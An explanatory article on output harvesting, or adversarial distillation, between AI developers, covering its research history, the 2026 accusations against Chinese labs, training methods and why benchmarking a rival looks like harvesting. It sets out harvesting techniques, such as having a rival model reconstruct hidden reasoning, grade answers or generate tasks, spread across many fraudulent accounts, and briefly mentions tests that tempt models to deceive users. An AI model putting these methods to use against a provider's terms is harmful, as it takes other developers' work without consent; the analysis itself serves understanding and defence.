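# Output harvesting between AI developers, its overlap with benchmarking, and its treatment as a security threat

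## What output harvesting is and where the idea came from

Output harvesting is the collection of an AI model's outputs in bulk, without permission, to train or improve another model. It occurs mainly among the companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These companies sell access to their models, and a competitor that buys access can save the answers and train its own model on them. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. Developers routinely use this technique on their own models, and it predates the dispute over using it on someone else's.

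### What a customer of a model receives

A provider is a developer that sells access to its model. People mostly use the model through a chat page, but anyone who wants thousands of answers uses the API (application programming interface), which lets software send requests to the model and receive its outputs. Each request names a model, contains text called the prompt, and may set options such as how much effort the model should use. The model stays on computers that the provider controls or rents.

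Many current models write out step-by-step working, called a reasoning trace, before their final answer, and providers differ in how much of it they share. OpenAI's customer guide, *Reasoning models*, includes a sample request for the capital of France. The response is one sentence naming Paris and, because the request included it, a short summary of the reasoning. The trace stays hidden, although the customer pays for every token of it (tokens are the word fragments by which providers count and price text). Anthropic's equivalent guide for Claude, *Thinking*, explains that customers can opt in to a summary of the steps, but on the newer models the default is an empty block, and no setting returns the raw trace.

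Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but the Claude 4 models that followed returned a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, a page for customers using Claude through Amazon's cloud. The Chinese developer DeepSeek still returns the full reasoning through its API, in a field separate from the answer, according to its *Thinking Mode* page. In an older documentation page, DeepSeek told customers that they could "view, display, and distill" this reasoning.

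### Teachers, students and graders

In distillation, one model (the student) trains on the outputs of another (the teacher). *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (Chen and Du, 2026), for example, used Qwen2.5-7B as the teacher and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B as the student. Distillation is legitimate when the teacher's owner allows it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, counts distillation as authorised when it takes place inside one company or when an open model's licence permits it. Its issue brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses the term "adversarial distillation" only for cases where outsiders work from outputs alone, often in breach of the provider's terms.

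Developers can use a teacher in two kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model further so that it learns to reproduce example answers. A developer might collect ten thousand solved programming problems from a teacher and adjust the student until it tends to write the same solutions. In reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks without example answers to reproduce, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. For example, it might try to solve an equation twenty times while a program checks which attempts reached the right result.

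When a program can't check a task's result, developers often use a grader, which is a model that scores another model's answers. A grader might judge an essay against a list of criteria and give it seven out of ten.

Using a rival's model as a grader can also be output harvesting, because scores can train a model just as examples can. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accused three Chinese developers of harvesting from Claude, alleged that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics to produce scores for reinforcement learning. A developer that harvests this way collects the scores and need not train its own model to imitate the rival model's text.

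### Measuring, working, training

A developer can do three things with a rival's model. It can benchmark the model by measuring its performance on set tasks, often beside a model of its own. It can use the model as a work tool, as when an engineer asks it to find a bug. Or it can train its own model on the outputs, which is output harvesting if the rival has not allowed it. An engineer who gets a rival model's help with training software may well end up with a better model, but this is not output harvesting because her model does not learn from the rival's outputs as examples or scores.

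All three uses can begin with the same request. Suppose a developer sends a difficult mathematics problem and asks for full working. For measurement, someone compares the result with an answer key; for work, someone uses the result; and for training, a program saves the problem and solution as a training example. These cases differ only in what happens after the response leaves the provider's computers. *DistillGuard* (2026), a study of defences against distillation, assumes that the provider can alter or shorten a response before sending it but cannot inspect what the recipient then does with it.

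A harvesting request can look ordinary. Anthropic's example is a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with "complete and transparent reasoning". Many paying customers could have written that. Anthropic was suspicious because it saw variations of such a prompt tens of thousands of times, across hundreds of coordinated accounts. The Frontier Model Forum also concedes that every harvesting method on its list has benign uses.

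One project can combine all three uses, and academic projects have done so openly. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained small models on ChatGPT's answers, measured the results against ChatGPT, and used GPT-4 as one of their graders. They gathered most of their training data from public sources where users had posted their conversations, including roughly 50,000 dialogues from the sharing site ShareGPT, so OpenAI could not have detected that collection by monitoring its own API traffic.

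### Why harvesting is not weight theft

A large language model consists of billions of learned numbers, called its weights. Weight theft is stealing the file that holds these numbers, either by breaking into a computer or by having an insider copy it. A harvester doesn't need access to that file, and instead sends requests that the API is meant to answer and keeps the responses. The campaigns that companies described in 2026 did involve fraudulent accounts, but the fraud was in misrepresenting who was sending the requests.

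*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) helps explain why a model can be copied without access to its weights file. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean observed that one can equally think of a model's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, although people tend to identify it with the weights. A second model with entirely different weights, or even a different design, can learn roughly the same mapping from enough examples of inputs and outputs.

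"Roughly" is the important word. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, a review of research on copying image classifiers, set out two common measures of a copy. Accuracy is the share of test questions that the copy gets right. Fidelity is the share on which the copy $\hat{f}$ agrees with the original $f$, right or wrong:

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(\hat{f}(x_i) = f(x_i)\big)$$

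Here $x_1$ to $x_N$ are the test inputs, and the symbol $\mathbb{1}$ counts 1 for each agreement and 0 for each disagreement. Stolen weights compute the same function as the original, so their fidelity is 1. A student's fidelity is normally lower, though a student can still be accurate, since it may be right where its teacher is wrong. A commercial rival presumably cares about accuracy and very little about fidelity. (With free-flowing text the measures become looser, because two good answers seldom match word for word.)

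Someone who steals weights and has suitable computers can run the model immediately, but a harvester has only text or scores, and still needs a capable model to start from and the computing power to train it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the quality of the copy depends partly on that computing power and partly on how many outputs the harvester can obtain.

### From compression to accusation

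Distillation began as a way of making models smaller. The best results often came from an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged, but running all of them for every user was slow and expensive. In 2015, Hinton and colleagues proposed training one small model to imitate the group, and credited Rich Caruana and his collaborators with pioneering the strategy. *Distilling Model Knowledge*, a thesis from the same year, traces related work back to "model compression" in 2006 and credits Hinton and colleagues with introducing the term "knowledge distillation".

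Their method made use of more than the teacher's final answers. An image classifier gives a probability to every possible label, and the small probabilities carry information: a picture of a BMW is unlikely to pass for a garbage truck, but far less likely to pass for a carrot. The student learned to match these probabilities, which the researchers called soft targets. To make the small ones large enough to matter, they computed each probability $q_i$ from the model's raw scores $z_i$ with an adjustable "temperature" $T$:

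$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Raising $T$ flattens the distribution. In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the usual way without the large network's extra regularisation, made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large network's soft targets at a temperature of 20, it made 74. Hinton and colleagues controlled both networks, so they could read the probabilities directly. A harvester who receives only text has just the finished answer, which carries less information.

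A year later the same basic situation, one party learning a model from its outputs, appeared in the security literature as an attack. Amazon, Google and others had begun to sell predictions through APIs, and Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, asked whether a customer could buy enough of them to reconstruct the model. They called this model extraction, which remains the research term for copying a model's behaviour through queries alone. For simple models the answer was an emphatic yes. Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions, turns an input $\mathbf{x}$ with $d$ features into a confidence value $p$:

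$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+\beta)}} \quad\text{so that}\quad \ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+\beta$$

Each query therefore gives the attacker one linear equation in the $d+1$ unknown weights, $\mathbf{w}$ and $\beta$, so $d+1$ random queries are usually enough to recover the actual parameters. The attack on Amazon's service took 650 queries and 70 seconds for one model. On BigML, a smaller service, the researchers used a different method to extract a decision tree with 1,150 queries, which would have cost less than six dollars at BigML's prices. They had trained the target models in their own accounts. Extraction still worked when a service returned only labels, without confidence values, but it could need up to a hundred times as many queries.

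Extraction cannot be so exact with a large language model that returns only text, and some researchers doubted that it was much of a threat even to mid-sized models. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argued that an attacker's costs are usually comparable to the victim's. In its example, people could label a standard set of 60,000 small images for about 2,400 dollars. An attacker who starts with no relevant images needs some 20 million queries, and so saves money only if each costs less than 0.00012 dollars. An attacker who already has 3,000 suitable images saves money at any price below 80 cents a query, but is mostly using the victim's model as a labelling service. This seems a fair criticism of the work on image classifiers. It applies less well to chatbots, because their answers can replace written work by skilled people and suitable questions are easy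 to find.

By then, several groups had already built cheap imitations of proprietary chatbots by training models on the chatbots' outputs. These included Alpaca, Vicuna, Koala and GPT4All, all released in 2023. Vicuna's developers claimed it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande and colleagues tested this approach by training their own imitations. The results impressed them at first, because crowd workers rated about 70% of the outputs as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, training on a broad mix of conversations brought no improvement over the starting model, and sometimes made it worse. The imitations had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its grasp of facts.

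Narrow imitation worked much better. The same researchers took ten factual questions with answers, had ChatGPT generate 6,000 similar ones, and trained models on those alone. Accuracy on that type of question rose quickly towards ChatGPT's. The study therefore suggests that developers can cheaply copy one skill at a time, but not all of a chatbot's abilities at once. The models it trained were small, with at most 13 billion parameters, and they learned from a chatbot that predated reasoning traces.

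Describing output harvesting as an attack became common in the language-model industry in 2026. Yusuf Mahmood's written testimony to a US House committee cites three disclosures from that February: a letter to the committee from OpenAI and a Google threat report, both dated the 12th, and Anthropic's post of the 23rd. The Frontier Model Forum published its brief on "adversarial distillation" on the same day as Anthropic's post. IAPS's policy memo *AI Distillation Attacks* records that the White House issued a memorandum titled "Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models" on 23 April.

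Usage has not fully settled. Anthropic writes of "distillation attacks", while a House bill described in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* keeps the older language of model extraction. A committee advanced that bill the day before the White House memorandum. "Adversarial" means that the teacher's owner did not agree, and adds nothing about technique. By the autumn the adjective was no longer necessary. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported an allegation against the Chinese developer Moonshot, and its headline used "distilling" alone to name the charge.

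## How a rival's outputs improve another model

The developers who imitated ChatGPT in 2023 collected little besides its finished answers. Harvesters now have more options, and the Frontier Model Forum lists five. A harvester can ask the rival's model to write out its reasoning, criticise reasoning that the harvester supplies, or explain how it arrives at a grade. The other two options are collecting ordinary answers and training a separate model to tell the rival's answers from those of the student, the model the harvester is trying to improve. Anthropic describes a sixth option, in which the rival's model invents tasks for the student to practise on.

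Each method feeds supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or both.

### Finished answers

The simplest method is to send a large set of prompts to the rival's model and save each prompt with its answer. The Frontier Model Forum calls this synthetic data generation. The method is attractive because nobody has to write the training examples by hand. A harvester can also build a labelled image dataset by uploading images and asking the model to label them.

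Supervised fine-tuning turns each saved answer into a series of small prediction exercises. The student receives the question $x$ and the first few tokens of the teacher's answer, and it gives a probability to every token that could come next. If the whole answer consists of the tokens $y_1$ to $y_n$, the loss (the number that training tries to reduce) is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

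Here $\theta$ stands for the student's weights and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. The loss adds up the logarithms of the probabilities the student gave to the teacher's tokens, then reverses the sign. A token that the student gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while a token it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. The student therefore changes most where its predictions were furthest from the teacher's text. Gudibande and colleagues computed this loss only on ChatGPT's side of each conversation, so that their students learned to answer questions rather than write them.

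The classic form of distillation, which Hinton and colleagues described in 2015, uses the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives probability $q$ to each token $v$ in its vocabulary, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prob}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \sum_{v} q(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \ln p_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose a sentence begins "The film was", and the teacher model gives 40% to "good", 30% to "long" and smaller shares to other words. A saved answer contains only one of these words, but a student model trained on the probabilities learns from all of them at once. (Hinton and colleagues also raised the temperature of both the teacher's and the student's probabilities.) Outsiders can seldom train a student this way, because most APIs do not expose the full list of next-token probabilities.

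A harvester who sees only the teacher's text, and not its token probabilities, needs more text but can otherwise train a model in the same way. *On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025), an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, points out that training on text sampled from the teacher leads to the same objective as training on its probabilities. If the teacher picks token $v$ with probability $q(v)$, the average text loss at that position is $-\sum_v q(v) \ln p_\theta(v)$, which is also the probability loss. This argument assumes that the harvester receives everything the teacher wrote, which is not the case when a provider hides the reasoning trace.

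In the 2023 experiments, training on finished answers transferred mostly style, plus narrow skills that the data covered densely. As Gudibande and colleagues increased the training data from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens, human ratings soon stopped rising. In one example, a user asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another. The best imitation model gave an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, as ChatGPT did, but its technical content was completely wrong. The researchers argued that ChatGPT had absorbed far more knowledge from the web than the imitation model had, and that imitation data perhaps a thousand times smaller than the model's original training data could not make up the difference.

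Copying text also leaves the student badly prepared for its own mistakes. Lu explains that the student trains only on situations the teacher gets into, so if it makes an early error that the teacher never makes, it has seen no example of how to recover. Lu compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a novice ends up in. The problem grows with the length of the task, so it matters a good deal for coding agents, which may take a hundred steps or more per job.

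### Reasoning traces

The final answer to a hard mathematics problem may be a single number, which gives the student very little to imitate. If the harvester also has the teacher's working $z$, the loss splits into two parts:

$$-\ln p_\theta(z, y \mid x) = -\ln p_\theta(z \mid x) \;-\; \ln p_\theta(y \mid x, z)$$

A student model trained on a rival's reasoning traces and answers learns to produce the working and to get from the working to the answer. Since the working can run to thousands of tokens, it provides nearly all of the training signal. The student learns from examples how to break up a problem, drop an approach that fails and check a result, and it then writes similar working when given a new problem.

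A model can improve by training on very few traces. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) chose 1,000 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and collected traces and answers from a Google Gemini model that at the time returned its reasoning through the API. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on this data in 26 minutes using 16 high-end chips. The model solved 8 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, before the training and 15 after it. It solved 17 when the researchers also made it keep reasoning at points where it would have stopped. Training on their full pool of 59,000 examples, without the forced extra reasoning, gave 16. With only 30 problems, a difference of one or two could easily be chance, but the jump from 8 to 15 is less likely to be.

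This need not contradict the 2023 finding that imitation hardly improves ability, because the conditions were different. The student in *s1* was larger than the 2023 students and had far better original training. *s1* suggests that this training had already given the student the ability to reason, and that the 1,000 examples merely activated it. The training text was also different, since chatbot answers in 2023 contained only the working that the chatbot showed the user. And *s1* targeted one kind of skill, like the narrow imitation that had already worked in 2023. Nobody has shown that 1,000 traces can transfer a rival's general knowledge, and the reasons Gudibande and colleagues gave for doubting it still seem sound.

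Most providers now hide their models' reasoning traces, and the most direct way around this is to ask for the reasoning in the prompt. The Frontier Model Forum describes harvesters who send difficult science problems, or images and documents, and save each prompt with the answer and the reasoning. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek gave Claude completed answers and asked it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind them step by step. Such a reconstruction may well leave out the wrong turns and checks in the original reasoning. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's actual traces.

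Two providers have measured the original trace's value as training data by comparing it with a summary. The first comparison accompanied Anthropic's October post *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic trained models on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, says that models trained on full traces scored 80.4% and those trained on summarised traces scored 71.8%, a difference of 8.6 points, or 43 problems. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6%, according to Faros AI's *What engineering leaders need to know about Claude Opus 4.8*, so training on full traces left a gap to the teacher about half as large as training on summaries did.

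SWE-bench Verified no longer ranks the top models well. It can still be used within one experiment to compare a student model trained on full traces with one trained on summaries, because any familiarity with the problems from earlier training should help both about equally. The comparison shows the advantage of full traces but not how much of either score came from distillation, since a good student model would have solved many of these problems before it.

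The second comparison, from November, appears in OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*. A teacher model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models, worked on programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI started two students from the same model and trained one on the teacher's full traces and the other on the summaries customers see. Both students then received a light round of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct results. They were tested on two cybersecurity benchmarks, including ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as browser components. The scores below come from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026).

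| Test | Stage of training | Reasoning budget (tokens) | Summaries | Full traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | About 520,000 | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | About 520,000 | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | About 16,000 | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | About 520,000 | 1.5% | 13.3% |
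| SEC-bench Pro | After reinforcement learning | About 520,000 | 30.6% | 38.4% |

The student trained on full traces won every time when it had a large token budget, but lost when the budget was small, probably because it had learned to write at length and ran out of tokens before it finished. OpenAI concluded that large numbers of full traces can teach skills that apply beyond the teacher's original tasks. The design offers some support for this, because the teacher's work was defensive and ExploitBench tests attacks.

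The table also shows that a student can improve substantially without full traces. On SEC-bench Pro, reinforcement learning raised the score of the student trained on summaries from 1.5% to 30.6%, a gain of 29 points. The student trained on full traces scored only 8 points higher after reinforcement learning. On both tests, the student trained on summaries did better after reinforcement learning than the student trained on full traces had done before it. Hiding traces therefore makes a harvester's data less useful, but the data still has value.

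Anthropic and OpenAI both hide their traces and have an interest in showing that hiding them matters. But their results point in the same direction as experiments on open models, in which students trained on shortened traces have generally lost some accuracy but trained several times faster. The size of the effect is less certain and probably depends on the student, the type of task and how much detail the summaries keep.

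### The rival as a grader

In reinforcement learning, the student writes the text and needs a score for each attempt. Where a program can check the result, the score can be very simple. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), a description of a coding model by the company that built it, gives the reward as

$$R = S - \lambda_e C$$

where $S$ is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed, $C$ is what the attempt cost, and $\lambda_e$ sets how heavily cost counts at each level of effort $e$. No such check exists for an essay or a piece of advice. There a harvester can replace $S$ with a grade from the rival's model, for instance by turning seven out of ten into a reward $r = 0.7$.

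Training then looks for the weights that give the highest average reward over the student's own attempts at a task $x$:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

A standard way of doing this is to move the weights in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $b$ is a baseline, often the average reward of several attempts at the same task. Suppose the rival's model gives four essays 0.7, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.4. The average is 0.6, so training makes essays like the one with 0.9 more likely, makes the two with 0.4 less likely, and slightly favours the one with 0.7.

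In this way the student picks up the rival model's standards without copying its sentences. It can also pick up the faults in those standards. For example, if the grader tends to rate long answers higher, the student will learn to write them.

The method uses a lot of queries because every attempt needs a grade. Ten thousand tasks with 16 attempts each would require 160,000 grades for a single pass. Anthropic counted just over 150,000 exchanges in the whole campaign it attributed to DeepSeek, some of which were for grading. A harvester can use fewer queries by collecting a smaller set of grades and training its own grader on them. It can also ask the rival's model which of two answers is better and train on these preferences. *The distillation panic*, an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, lists preference data and answer checking among the common uses of a stronger model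 in training.

A score alone carries little information. In an example from Lu, the student answers "21" to an arithmetic question and learns that this is wrong, but not whether it misjudged the order of operations or made an arithmetic error. Two of the methods on the Frontier Model Forum's list extract more information per query. In one, the harvester asks for the full evaluation behind a grade, including the criteria, the errors found and the weight given to each. In the other, it submits a piece of reasoning and asks the rival's model to criticise and improve it. The Forum presents this second method mainly as a way to infer how the rival's model structures its reasoning. It could also help the student learn to recover from mistakes, since the harvester can submit the student's own failed attempts and train it on the corrected versions.

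Developers who control the teacher can use a better method, the "on-policy distillation" of Lu's title, in which the teacher grades every token the student writes. This gives detailed feedback on the student's own attempts, but it normally requires the teacher's probabilities, so outsiders can seldom use it. According to Cognition, Moonshot used the method in-house for its model Kimi K3, training a separate expert model for each combination of subject area and effort level and then merging the experts' abilities into one model.

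### The rival as a source of tasks

Reinforcement learning also needs a large supply of tasks, and writing good ones is slow. Anthropic says the harvesting it has seen has two aims, collecting good answers for direct training and generating tens of thousands of unique tasks. A coding task might include a description of a bug, the files that contain it and a test that passes once someone has fixed it.

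Gudibande and colleagues used a simple version of task generation for their narrow imitation of ChatGPT. In each prompt, they showed ChatGPT five randomly chosen question-and-answer pairs and asked for similar but distinct ones. Their student models learned to reproduce the answers. A developer using reinforcement learning would instead use the answers only to check the student model's attempts.

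A student trained like this may never see the rival's model solve anything. The rival's model supplies the problems and a way to check solutions, and the student has to find the solutions itself. This probably transfers less per query than a trace does, but it avoids the limits of imitation. Because the reward depends on success, the student could find a better solution than the rival's model would have found.

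The tasks have to match the student's ability. In the update rule above, a task that the student always fails or always solves gives every attempt the same reward, so $r - b$ is zero and the student learns nothing from it. The tests also need to reject bad solutions, since the student will learn to exploit any that don't. Cognition tripled the number of its training environments for SWE-2 and used earlier versions of the model to make the checks harder to exploit. A developer with a strong enough model can therefore do some of this work without a rival's outputs.

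### A discriminator between student and teacher

The remaining method on the Frontier Model Forum's list has the somewhat misleading name "prompt generation for reinforcement learning". The harvester sends the same prompts to the rival's model and to its own student, and trains a third model, called a discriminator, to tell which answer came from which. If $D(x,y)$ is the probability that the discriminator gives to an answer being the teacher's, its loss on one pair of answers is

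$$\mathcal{L}_D = -\ln D(x, y^{\text{teacher}}) - \ln\big(1 - D(x, y^{\text{student}})\big)$$

The harvester then trains the student by reinforcement learning, with $D(x, y^{\text{student}})$ or something close to it as the reward. As the student improves, the harvester retrains the discriminator on the newer answers. When the discriminator can do no better than guess, $D$ is 0.5 for every answer and the student has no more to learn from it.

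Using a discriminator takes fewer queries than using the rival's model as a grader, because the harvester collects the teacher's answers once and the discriminator does all further scoring on the harvester's own computers. It also has an advantage over copying text, because the student trains on its own attempts.

The weakness of training with a discriminator is that the reward measures how closely the student's outputs resemble the teacher's. The discriminator may detect the teacher's phrasing more easily than its correctness, in which case the student would learn the teacher's style without becoming as accurate, much as the 2023 imitations did. The Frontier Model Forum gives no measurements for the method, and Anthropic does not mention it in its account of the three Chinese developers' campaigns, so its practical importance is hard to judge.

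### What the student still has to bring

All of these methods start from a model that is already capable. Gudibande and colleagues tested how much this matters by varying both the student model and the data. More imitation data did little for their benchmark results, but a larger starting model improved them steadily. They concluded that open developers should work on better base models, meaning models that have had only their initial training on large amounts of text. They also expected imitation to be useful to anyone who already had a strong base model, as a substitute for paying people to write examples. This fits later results such as *s1*, where the 26 minutes of training started from a model that someone else had already trained on trillions of tokens.

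A harvester must therefore build a strong base model or find one with open weights. The second option is fairly easy, and SWE-2 is an example of what a company can add to such a model. Cognition built it from Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and had already been through extensive reinforcement learning for coding. Cognition's own reinforcement learning raised the model's score from 44.2% to 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1 Main, a coding benchmark that Cognition maintains, and from 68.5% to 73.0% on DeepSWE 1.1, another coding benchmark. On Terminal-Bench 4, a harder test, it rose from 21.5% to 27.3%, still less than half of GPT-6 Astra's 57.9%.

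These gains of five or six points are similar to the difference between full traces and summaries in the Anthropic and OpenAI tests. The benchmarks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that good reinforcement learning on a developer's own tasks can matter as much as access to a rival's hidden reasoning. Such training takes considerable engineering. To train SWE-2, which is almost three times the size of its previous model, Cognition had to generate attempts faster and reduce memory use.

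Computing power limits the harvester at several points. Longer traces mean more tokens to train on, and a student that has learned to reason at length takes more computing power to run. Reinforcement learning adds to the demand because it requires generating many attempts at each task, most of which the developer will throw away. Anthropic argues that harvesting at scale itself requires advanced chips.

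It is hard to say how much of a finished model's ability came from a rival. Interconnects argues that much of what people call distillation, unlike training a competing product directly on GPT-5.5's answers, has many stages, which obscure the teacher's contribution. A developer might use a GPT model only to produce a first batch of synthetic data, train a small data-processing model on it, and use that small model to help prepare data for the main one. GPT would then have contributed to the final model, even though that model never trained on text GPT wrote.

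## Why benchmarking a rival looks like harvesting it

Developers also send thousands of questions to a rival's model to find out how good it is, and hardly anyone in the industry objects. When Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in 2025, OpenAI's communications chief defended testing other companies' models as "industry standard", according to TechRepublic's *Claude API Controversy*. Anthropic accused OpenAI of breaking its terms but said it would keep allowing access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, as The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* reported. Both companies accept benchmarking in principle, but a provider can seldom tell from its API traffic whether a competitor is benchmarking.

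### Two runs side by side

Suppose one developer wants to compare its new model with a rival's in mathematics and programming, and another wants training data in the same subjects. Each writes a script and leaves it running overnight.

| Step | Benchmark run | Harvesting run | What the provider sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose tasks | Problems with known answers, hard enough to separate good models | Problems with known answers, hard enough to teach the student something | Nothing yet |
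| Send them | Every problem, several times | Every problem, once or several times | Many similar requests in a short time |
| Ask for working | To see where the model goes wrong | To have working to train on | Requests for step-by-step solutions |
| Save the transcripts | To recheck the scores later | To build a training set | Nothing |
| Check the answers | Count the correct ones | Throw out the wrong ones | Nothing |
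| Use the results | Write a report | Train the student | Nothing |

The two developers may well choose the same problems. *DistillGuard* imitated a harvester by collecting a teacher model's answers to 10,000 prompts, including 3,000 problems from MATH, a public collection of competition mathematics. It then tested the student models on MATH-500, a set of 500 such problems. The teacher also had to answer the benchmark questions, because the study measured how much each defence would worsen the answers that honest customers receive. A provider in the teacher's position would have received competition problems for both purposes and could not have told them apart by their wording.

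Benchmarkers send tasks in bulk, and repeat them, for a statistical reason. A model that solves a problem once may fail it the next time, so a single attempt per task gives a noisy score. With $n$ tasks and $k$ attempts at each, the standard error of the average score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_{\text{task}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{attempt}}^2}{k}\right)}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{task}}^2$ is how much the model's chance of success varies between tasks and $\sigma_{\text{attempt}}^2$ is the luck involved in each attempt. Take 500 tasks, an average score of 50% and equal amounts of both kinds of variation (0.125 each). One attempt per task gives a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, and four attempts bring it down to 1.8. That is a worthwhile gain when two leading models may differ by a point or two.

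Harvesters can also benefit from repeating questions. *DistillGuard* simulated a naive harvester who asks each question once, but it notes that a more sophisticated one could ask several times and combine the answers, or check them and discard the wrong ones. A harvester who checks answers against a key has in effect run the benchmark while building the training set.

Benchmarkers also have good reason to keep every transcript, because they can't find an automatic grader's mistakes without going back to the text. One of the safety tests OpenAI (2025) ran on Claude measured its resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Claude seemed to do worse than OpenAI's own model o3, but did about as well once OpenAI allowed for the grader's mistakes.

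Harvesters also run benchmarks. In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies. The agencies allege that the companies use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" to notice when a provider has started tampering with its answers. Some of the traffic in a harvesting campaign is therefore real benchmarking, done to avoid collecting altered answers.

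### Two thousand transcripts

A benchmark of 500 tasks with four attempts at each produces 2,000 transcripts. This is an ordinary size for a test, and twice the number of reasoning traces that produced the improvement in *s1*. A developer that has finished an honest benchmark may therefore have a small but useful training set, even if it didn't intend to collect one.

The comparison somewhat overstates the benchmark's value as training data. The *s1* examples covered 1,000 different questions, while the benchmark has only 500. If the rival solves 60% of its attempts, 800 of the 2,000 transcripts contain wrong answers. *s1* also used full reasoning traces, which most providers have since stopped returning. The developer has a self-interested reason not to train on the transcripts, because its model's score on its own benchmark would become meaningless. But it could retire the benchmark first,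 as companies often do.

Real tests easily reach this size. OpenAI's tests of Claude included 13 scenarios designed to tempt a model into deceiving the people it worked for. OpenAI ran each scenario 100 times, producing 1,300 transcripts per model. Tests for rare behaviour need this much repetition or more. If a model deceives its user in one run out of a hundred, a set of 100 runs will miss the behaviour about 37% of the time, since $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$.

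The campaigns that providers complain about are much larger. Anthropic attributed more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. If one exchange is one attempt at a task, these totals correspond to 75, 1,700 and 6,500 runs of the 2,000-transcript benchmark. A rival's model doesn't change between releases, so a developer needs to run each benchmark only once per version and setting. A busy testing team could do 75 runs, but it is hard to think of a testing programme that would need 6,500.

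For DeepSeek, then, the total shows very little, and the accusation depends on Anthropic's other evidence, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and prompts that asked Claude to reconstruct its reasoning. The larger totals are also hard to interpret because Anthropic does not define an exchange. It says that Moonshot and MiniMax targeted coding and tool use, where a model works as an agent and may need a new request for every step. If each request counts as an exchange and each attempt at a task takes 100 requests, an honest developer testing a coding agent on 500 tasks, four times each, would generate 200,000 exchanges, more than Anthropic counted for DeepSeek. On the same assumptions, 13 million exchanges would be 130,000 attempts, or 65 runs of that benchmark.

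Sixty-five runs is still a lot of testing for one rival's models within one campaign, so a total in the millions makes benchmarking an unlikely explanation. Ordinary work is harder to rule out, because a company whose engineers use coding agents all day could reach millions of exchanges without saving any of them for training. The agencies' advisory says that MiniMax both harvested from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and used it for its own software development.

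A large total may also be spread across many accounts that each send little. Anthropic counted about 16 million exchanges across some 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 670 per account. A benchmarker who sends 2,000 requests from one account under its own name is three times as active as the average account in the alleged campaigns, so a cap on requests per account would stop the benchmarker first. Volume helps a provider distinguish harvesting from benchmarking only after it has worked out which accounts belong together.

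### From a published score to a training set

Several common practices lie between measuring a rival's model and training on its answers. They differ in how much information passes from the rival's outputs into the new model. This amount can be given a rough upper limit in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Bits don't measure the information's value, but they help show where the amount rises sharply from one practice to the next.

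A developer may benchmark a rival's model only to publish the result next to its own. Nobody would call this copying, because the developer doesn't use any information from the test to change its model.

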